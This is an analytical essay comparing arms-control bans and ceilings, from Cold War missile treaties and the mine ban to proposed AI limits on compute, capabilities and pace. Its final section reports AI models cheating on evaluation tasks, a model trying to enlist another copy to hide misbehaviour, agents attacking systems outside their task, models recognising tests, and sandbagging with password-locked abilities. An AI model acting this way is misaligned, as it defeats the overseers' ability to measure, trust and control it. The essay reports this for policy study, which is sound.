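Franck's comparison of two definitions of the continental shelf, the seabed a coastal state may exploit, shows that clear rules need not be simple. A 1958 convention extended the shelf to a depth of 200 metres or as far beyond that as a state could exploit the seabed, so the boundary moved outward as drilling improved. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention used distances and sediment thickness, which was much more technical but left governments less room to argue. By this standard, a ceiling can be as clear as a ban if its counting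 rules are good. Franck also warned that very simple rules, which he called "idiot rules", can produce absurd results in unforeseen circumstances and then lose support.

### From clarity to stigma to compliance

The case for a total ban depends on three steps. A clear line has to make violations easy for everyone to recognise. Recognised violations then have to attract enough blame to make the weapon itself shameful. Finally, that shame has to lead governments to give up the weapon even when it would be useful. The evidence is strongest for the first step and weakest for the claim that a clear rule creates the shame.

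In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) surveyed attempts to control weapons from ancient times to New START. Complete bans, such as those on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, mostly held. Rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances, such as the limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities, collapsed in wartime. By their account, Hitler at first held back from attacking British cities because he feared retaliation, but then German bombers hit central London by mistake and Britain responded in kind.

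This pattern supports Schelling, but armies could usually do without the weapons that states banned completely, whereas submarines and bombers were extremely valuable. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrain a weapon. They also found that the complicated treaties between Washington and Moscow often worked, which they attribute to there being only two parties and to the limits applying in peacetime. That exception covers every American–Soviet ceiling discussed so far.

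In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price traced how using gas became shameful. Gas was not obviously crueller than shells that tore men apart, but governments had agreed at The Hague in 1899, before gas had proved effective, not to use gas shells, so the armies that used gas in the First World War were already breaking a rule. The rule covered only projectiles, and Germany released its first large gas cloud from cylinders. The stigma survived this loophole, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war altogether. Scharre and Lamberth trace the stigma further back, to ancient prohibitions on poison, and remark that the choice of which weapons to condemn is "not always logical".

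The INF Treaty is evidence that a clear ban is not enough to create a stigma. For thirty-one years neither party could own a ground-launched missile with a range of 1,000 km, yet such missiles never became shameful, and the same missiles on ships remained acceptable. The use of nuclear weapons, by contrast, carries a stigma even though the nuclear powers have never accepted a treaty banning it, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

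In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald examined American decisions about nuclear weapons from 1945 to the 1991 Gulf War and argued that fear of retaliation could not fully explain why the United States held back against opponents that had none. Some of her best evidence is that in 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which they would hardly have wanted if it had not constrained them. Price and Tannenwald (1996) made a similar argument about gas, which the United States did not use against Japan in 1945 although Japan could do little to retaliate.

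The taboo may be weaker among the public. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. When a nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one, about half preferred the nuclear strike. Public opinion does not decide whether a government uses nuclear weapons, but the result suggests that the shame would do little to restrain a president who thought a nuclear strike would work better.

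Fear of retaliation is the main rival explanation, at least for gas. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a later passage in which Schelling wrote that the Geneva Protocol alone did not explain why the European powers refrained from using gas. The protocol gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose to, and each side enforced it by threatening to reply in kind. Scharre and Lamberth note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke the protocol. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale but did not use it against countries that could retaliate in kind, and Assad gassed Syrians who had no way to respond.

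A clear line helps under either explanation, since a state that threatens to retaliate also needs to know when the other side has crossed it. But if states obey a ban mainly because they fear retaliation, the ban will give little protection to people who cannot retaliate.

### A strong norm without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, is a hard test of the argument. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. No government today claims a right to own them, so the norm is about as strong as any in arms control. But the convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

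The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Part of it was run by Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable for years. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues visited in the early 1990s and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that animals had died farther along the same line. By then a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that the programme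 existed.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to make violations easy to recognize. It bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a culture of anthrax is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it. Even the 66 deaths from anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 did not convince everyone that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, whereas one photograph of an SS-20 missile would have been enough to prove a violation of the INF Treaty.

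Stigma affected Soviet behaviour mainly by making the government hide its biological weapons programme. Secrecy also weakened the fear of retaliation. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting disused American sites in 1991. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to show that it was complying.

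A cap on biological weapons would have worked no better than the ban, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a single vial. From 1995 governments negotiated over an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose American companies' secrets. Most parties still appear to have complied with the convention. This is only weak evidence that the norm restrained them, because many probably saw little military use in biological weapons.

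### How the INF Treaty ended

The State Department announced in July 2014 that Russia had violated the INF Treaty's ban, which Russia denied then and afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty's Special Verification Commission met about the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving it. In December 2017 the Trump administration also announced economic measures against those who had worked on the Russian missile, and promised to drop both the measures and its own missile research if Russia complied. Both governments suspended their obligations in February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

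American officials did not at first regard the missile as a serious military threat. James Mattis, whom Trump had chosen as defence secretary, told senators in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". He was more worried that tolerating it would undermine other arms control agreements. By October 2018, with the missile in service, he called the situation "untenable". A few extra battalions might have been a dispute over numbers if the treaty had only set a ceiling, but under the ban they meant that Russia had a weapon the United States had promised never to have.

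A ban also leaves a violator no convenient way to return to compliance. A state that has exceeded a ceiling can retire a few old missiles and drop below it without admitting anything. To comply with the INF Treaty, Russia would have had to destroy every 9M729 missile, which would have looked like an admission that it had broken the treaty.

Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, put part of the blame on the treaty's rigidity. It had no regular review, so the parties had no routine occasion to ask whether it still suited them. Its commission met only when a party asked, and after October 2003 it did not meet again for thirteen years. By then other countries were building the banned missiles. In 2005 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, talked to American officials about leaving the treaty, and Russia later asked whether the two countries could end it together. The United States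 refused. Anderson and Nelson recommend regular reviews, like those the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty holds every five years. They also recommend inspections for as long as a treaty lasts, whereas the INF Treaty's ended after thirteen years.

Most of these faults had little to do with setting the limit at zero. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are also bans of unlimited duration, yet both have regular review conferences. And the treaty did not require Washington to wait until late 2016 to convene the commission. Anderson and Nelson criticise that delay too, because it may have led Moscow to think the Americans did not care very much.

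Because the ban covered the whole class, the parties had no number to renegotiate. If they had kept the Reykjavik formula of 100 warheads each outside Europe, Russia could have kept some medium-range missiles for its Asian neighbours and asked for more as those neighbours' arsenals grew. The United States could have asked for more to counter China's. They might not have agreed, however. From 2013 Russia denied having the missile at all, and the two governments could not have bargained over how many to allow while it did so.

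### SALT II and New START

SALT II had much less legal standing than the INF Treaty. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it, but as president he decided not to undercut it as long as the Soviets didn't either. In 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled so that a new one would not push the United States over the limit of 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads.

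Reagan kept to the SALT II limits while accusing the Soviets of violations. The treaty allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and Washington said the Soviet SS-25 was a second. Moscow said it was an improved version of an old missile. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer keep to the limits, and that November it exceeded one of them by putting a 131st bomber with cruise missiles into service. Moscow protested but said it would observe the limits for the time being. The arms talks continued, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty about a year later.

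SALT II fits Scharre and Lamberth's conclusion that an agreement's legal status has little bearing on whether states keep it. Fear of what the other side would do without the limits seems to have mattered more. The ceiling also let each government complain about a violation by the other without leaving the agreement.

Russia used the same kind of leeway when it suspended New START in 2023 but promised to keep to the limits. President Putin cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to bring about Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and took countermeasures. Washington did not withdraw over the small excess it suspected in 2024. It judged with high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's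 *New START on the Brink*. The treaty had about a year left, however, so there was little to gain by leaving early.

New START could not be extended beyond 5 February 2026 under its own terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026). In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the treaty expired without a formal agreement to keep observing the limits. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL (2026) reported. He also said that the United States could draw on its non-deployed nuclear weapons if the president chose,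 according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. Six months after the treaty expired, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, described a standstill in which Washington wanted a better agreement that included China and Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits. China still says that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 warheads each, must cut their arsenals substantially before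 it accepts limits on its own 600 or so.

New START left its parties a numerical limit that they could keep observing informally, as they had with SALT II, but having that limit was not enough to make them agree to do so.

### The mine ban loses five members

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Until 2025 no country had left it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left at the end of that year, and Finland followed in January 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia, which never joined, and all cited the Russian threat.

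Estonia's parliament did not lift its ban on transporting anti-personnel mines until October 2026, partly because Finland and American forces might need to move them through the country, according to European Pravda's *Парламент Эстонии отменил запрет на перевозку противопехотных мин по территории страны* (2026). Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has said his country could now mine its eastern border within 48 hours.

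Ukraine tried a middle course by declaring that it had suspended the convention for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the convention does not allow this. The convention also prevents a party's withdrawal from taking effect while that party is in an armed conflict. The reason for this rule is that governments most want mines when they are fighting, so a ban that lapsed in wartime would protect very few civilians. Under these terms, Ukraine has no legal way to use these mines against an invader that uses them heavily. This is the clearest case of a ban that leaves a party no room for partial compliance.

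The convention has survived these departures, which a treaty with two main parties could not have done. It still has about 162 members, and Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* notes that the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and Lebanon in 2026, during a conflict of its own. But the remaining members include few of the states that were most likely to use mines. The same article, citing the campaign group that monitors the ban, reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

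### Threat or design?

A simpler explanation for these endings is also possible: states abandon limits of any kind when they feel threatened. The Ottawa Convention's text was the same in 2025 as in 1999, but Russia had since invaded Ukraine. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped the ratification of SALT II. Putin tied his suspension of New START to the war in Ukraine, while DiNanno's case against renewing it was about China. Anderson and Nelson concede that Russian hostility to agreements made in a period of weakness would probably have endangered the INF Treaty whatever its merits.

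Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay in the mine ban, so threat alone does not explain which countries stay and which leave. Norway hosted the talks that completed the convention in 1997 and has campaigned for it since, so the stigma against mines may count for more there. Its border with Russia is also short and remote, which makes mines less useful to it than to Finland.

The best comparison of the two designs comes from 2011 to 2019, when the United States and Russia were bound by both a ban on ground-launched medium-range missiles and New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia broke the ban and, by American accounts, kept to the ceiling. The two governments and their quarrels were the same in both cases, which seems to favour ceilings, but Russia's interests alone could account for the difference. Russia wanted medium-range missiles and had little use for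 more strategic warheads than the ceiling allowed, and New START also limited the American forces Russia feared most.

The design probably had more effect on how the agreements broke down. Under a ban, a government that wanted a few of the missiles had to hide them or leave the treaty, and Russia hid them for years. Under a ceiling, a government that was angry with its partner could stop the inspections and still keep to the limit, as Russia did in 2023. The five countries that left the mine ban also wanted a banned weapon, but they gave notice and left. Secrecy would have gained them very little, because they had to tell neighbours and allies who were watching closely anyway, and the convention did not bind the country they were worried about.

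## What AI rules and proposals would ban, and what they would cap

Governments, researchers and companies have applied both bans and caps to artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes in the same text. The texts also control different things. Some forbid a use, as the Geneva Protocol forbade using gas in war but not owning it. Some forbid a capability, meaning something an AI system could do whether or not anyone asks it to. Proposals on autonomous weapons control a kind of system, as the INF Treaty controlled a kind of missile. Others limit an input, such as the chips and computing power needed to build a system.

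Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a training run's total FLOP measures how much computing it took. By 2025 the largest runs had passed 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

| Rule or proposal | Design | What it controls | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Ban | Uses | Law since 2024 |
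| American and Chinese statements on nuclear weapons (2024) | Ban on delegating one decision | A use | Political statements |
| Proposals on autonomous weapons | Ban on some, restrictions on others | Systems | No treaty; talks continue to 2028 |
| Statement on superintelligence (2025) | Ban until two conditions are met | A capability | Public appeal |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Bans that governments would choose | Uses and capabilities | Public appeal |
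| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Ban enforced through ceilings | A capability, through inputs | Draft that no state has adopted |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Trigger for duties | Systems, identified by an input | Law since 2024 |
| Calls to pace the frontier (2026) | Limit on speed | The rate at which capabilities improve | Two companies have promised one step |

### Bans on uses

The European Union's AI Act bans some practices outright. Under Article 5, nobody may supply or use AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans social scoring, which is rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated settings. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by collecting images in bulk from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions,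 except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use a personal profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and they may use live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. These bans have applied since February 2025. From 2 December 2026 the list also covers AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

Most of the EU AI Act's bans depend on where and why someone uses the software. A program that reads emotions is illegal in a classroom but can be legal in a shop. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not limit weapons.

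In the best-known rule on military use of AI, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statements were political, with no inspections and no definition of control. They cover only the decision itself, so both countries remain free to use AI in the warning and planning systems that inform it.

### Autonomous weapons after Geneva

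Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects a target from sensor data and attacks without anyone approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the class is defined by what a weapon does, not how it looks. Remotely piloted drones fall outside the class, while some weapons inside it use no AI.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Neither the ban nor the restrictions would set a permitted number of weapons. The ban's scope would depend on how "meaningfully" is interpreted, whereas the INF Treaty used a range in kilometres to define which missiles it banned.

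Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked the parties to spend one year negotiating a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A group of government experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be legally binding.

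The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. After a night of argument over a few words, the parties agreed early on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. They did not commit to binding rules, and they missed the 2026 deadline that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set for starting negotiations.

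Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Some observers and former military officers now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. Supporters of the mine ban took that route in the 1990s, and Russia and the United States never joined the resulting treaty.

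### Two appeals for prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence appeal for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", the usual name for AI that is far more capable than people. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The appeal has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

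The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, so the ban would apply before anyone had the technology. SALT II similarly banned seabed launchers, which neither side had. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but gives no test for deciding when a system has reached that point. The statement also doesn't name anyone to judge whether its two conditions for lifting the ban have been met. The INF Treaty, by contrast, defined the banned missiles numerically and had no conditions for lifting the ban.

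The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is broader and less specific. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September during the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They define a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

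The organisers endorse no particular red lines, because they want scientists and diplomats to define them, but they offer examples. The uses they suggest banning include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control, and mass surveillance. Under "behaviours" they list AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction, AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, and AI that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

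Several of these examples are narrower than the phrase "under any circumstances" suggests. Self-improving AI would be legal if a human had authorised it. The organisers would ban the development of a system that cannot be shut down, but only the deployment of one that helps with weapons of mass destruction. A company could therefore train a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and comply by keeping it off the market. For nuclear weapons, the organisers cite the agreement between the presidents of the United States and China, but their example would also cover other critical command decisions.

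By mid-2026 the organisers could point to six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. They reported that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- the safety of children

They had hoped that governments would endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that by the end of the year a UN resolution or a group of ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations. Their account of progress to mid-2026 lists no agreement between governments on the red lines. At the Geneva conference in November, governments were far from a binding rule on one of those red lines.

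### A ban enforced by ceilings

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles for the United States and China, with other countries to join later.

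The draft treaty's first article is a class ban. No party may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence "by any means", and each party must prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The rest of the treaty relies mainly on limits that inspectors could check without testing whether an AI meets that definition.

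| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 FLOP | None | No report or approval |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Monitored | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Exceptions for activities such as medical AI or self-driving cars |
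| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited above that level |
| Group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | None outside declared sites | Must be in a monitored facility |

The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, 73 days to reach 10^23 and two years to reach 10^24. The limit on chips supports the limit on training, because anyone who stayed just below 16 chips to avoid the inspectors would need years to complete a prohibited run.

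The lower limit for existing models addresses a problem that missile treaties solved by having countries destroy the missiles they already had. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not stop people from using these models, so they limit how much anyone may change them.

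The parties would have 120 days to move their large groups of chips into declared facilities and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

The treaty links these ceilings to the ban by presuming that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to determine how much computing went into a model, not whether it could destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

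The limit of 10^24 FLOP differs from SALT's ceilings because it caps the size of each run, not the number of runs. It most resembles the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. Such a rule also bans everything above the cap, which serves as a defining threshold like the INF Treaty's 500 km. The limit on chips likewise allows any number inside declared facilities but bans large groups outside them.

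The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 after three years, well inside the monitored band. They would therefore prohibit or supervise research on more efficient training methods and faster AI chips. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it.

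Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the parties would review the agreement every three years, and a party would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, compared with six under the INF Treaty. The parties could use sanctions against a state or company trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on its facilities.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed limiting computing by treaty and a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrowed elements from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

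### Why 10^25 FLOP is not a cap

The EU's AI Act also sets a FLOP threshold, but developers may legally exceed it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may also try to persuade the Commission that the model is less capable than its training compute implies.

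A developer that meets these duties may train a model with 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. By MIRI's count, about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, and GPT-4 was the first. The Act permits them all in principle, whereas MIRI's draft would prohibit a new run of 10^24. A cap makes an activity illegal above a number, while a trigger only changes what the developer has to do. MIRI's 10^22 threshold has elements of both, because developers would have to report a run and American and Chinese inspectors could refuse it.

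Some companies have set triggers for themselves based on a model's capabilities instead of computing power. According to the organisers of the Global Call, OpenAI's safety framework requires it to halt further development of a model with critical cyberattack capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. This works as a conditional ban, but the company can rewrite it.

### Limits on speed

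In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He pointed to AI's growing role in building later AI systems, and to a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked systems outside their assigned task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

His plan has three steps:

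1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law would otherwise prevent such cooperation.
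3. Democratic governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones, which Amodei expects to be much harder.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that OpenAI head Sam Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down but expected research to continue at the same speed, with companies withholding new capabilities from the public.

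Only the second and third steps would limit anything, since the evaluators would just check and report. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei does not want to stop training, and it gives no number or unit for the pace of development. A speed limit neither bans capabilities nor caps them, so they could eventually reach any level. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on safety. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States keeps its lead during the slowdown.

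In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the proposal's five central elements as a minimum, which Amodei does not want Congress to use as a reason to override state laws.

### When arms control has succeeded

The survey by Scharre and Lamberth, which found that complete bans mostly outlasted partial ones, also set out general criteria for arms control, drawing on earlier work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Scharre and Lamberth grouped the influences on whether arms control succeeds under two headings, and thought a proposal had the best chance when it did well on both.

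*Desirability* is a weapon's military value weighed against its horror, which can mean the injuries it causes, its indiscriminate effects or the instability it creates. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but states have kept them because they are far more useful.

*Feasibility* depends on whether states clearly understand what the rule forbids, whether they can follow it in practice, whether they can check on one another, and how many of them have to take part. The limits on submarine warfare were impractical because crews could not obey them without giving up much of the submarine's advantage.

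In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military AI was unworkable. "No AI" is a less clear rule than "no gas", and they compared it to nineteenth-century states promising to fight without industrial technology. They thought narrow rules on particular applications were more promising. They suggested, for example, that states that fear autonomous swarms could ban all small armed drones, whatever software the drones run. The INF Treaty's ban covered conventional as well as nuclear missiles, based on the same reasoning.

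They also warned against basing rules for a new technology on technical details that may change, and preferred rules about a weapon's purpose, such as the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. MIRI's draft treaty instead sets exact FLOP figures. Scher and colleagues argue that numbers prevent disputes over interpretation, and they rely on the technical body to adjust the numbers. But they define AI broadly so that developers cannot escape the treaty by inventing a new method.

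Scher and colleagues want worldwide enforcement. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years. But they think the two countries could bring in or restrain nearly everyone else, so the first negotiation would need only two parties, as SALT's did.

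The largest change since 2022 concerns whether a state would want the weapon at all. Scharre and Lamberth assumed that a state wants a weapon for itself and fears it in an enemy's hands, so it holds back only if the enemy does. MIRI argues that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, so a state would have reason to hold back even if it did not fear retaliation. The argument depends on leaders believing in the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough to stop.

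Amodei maintains that careful developers can make the risks very small, so more time for safety work would be enough. MIRI replies that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that even a five-year pause might be too short. Mowshowitz sides with the pessimists and calls the safety standards that Anthropic wants the industry to copy "woefully inadequate". If Amodei is right, a speed limit could be enough and a ban would delay medical and economic benefits for little gain, but if MIRI is right, a speed limit would only postpone the catastrophe.

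## Whether a banned AI capability could be seen, removed and contained

Inspectors could recognize an SS-20 missile by sight, without seeing it fired. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the file's appearance doesn't show what the model can do. People can find that out only by testing the model, and the result depends on the test.

### What a test can prove

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, had this problem in June 2026 when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR (2026) got three results from one set of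 runs.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Under a treaty banning models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been legal by the first method and illegal by the other two. The old argument over the size of Soviet nuclear tests was similar, but the two governments settled it by measuring explosions directly. METR had no direct measurement, so it relied on OpenAI's other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

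Tests are better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If inspectors watch a model break into a well-defended computer without help, they know it can do so. If it fails, they may have given it poor instructions or too little time, so the result is as inconclusive as the empty building that Thomas Halsted warned about in 1988.

The model may also detect that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to enlist another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

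The owner of a banned AI capability could hide it from inspectors. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects but normally on others, and the models complied. They also trained models to hide an ability until the user typed a password, so a model like this would look harmless to an inspector who did not know the password.

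The choice of test tasks matters even when nobody is cheating. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the research group tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Inspectors would also need the owner's cooperation. OpenAI gave METR access under a confidentiality agreement and reviewed the report before publication. METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that inspectors must be sure they are testing the model the owner uses. Some chips can run agreed software in a sealed area that neither side can read, which would help, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack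 by a government.

### Data centres, chips and electricity

The equipment that trains a model is much easier to see than the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia, based largely on satellite images. Analysts judged when each building had started operating from signs such as vapour above the cooling towers and the coloured smears that spinning cooling fans leave in the images. They estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and supplies its computers with 170 megawatts (MW).

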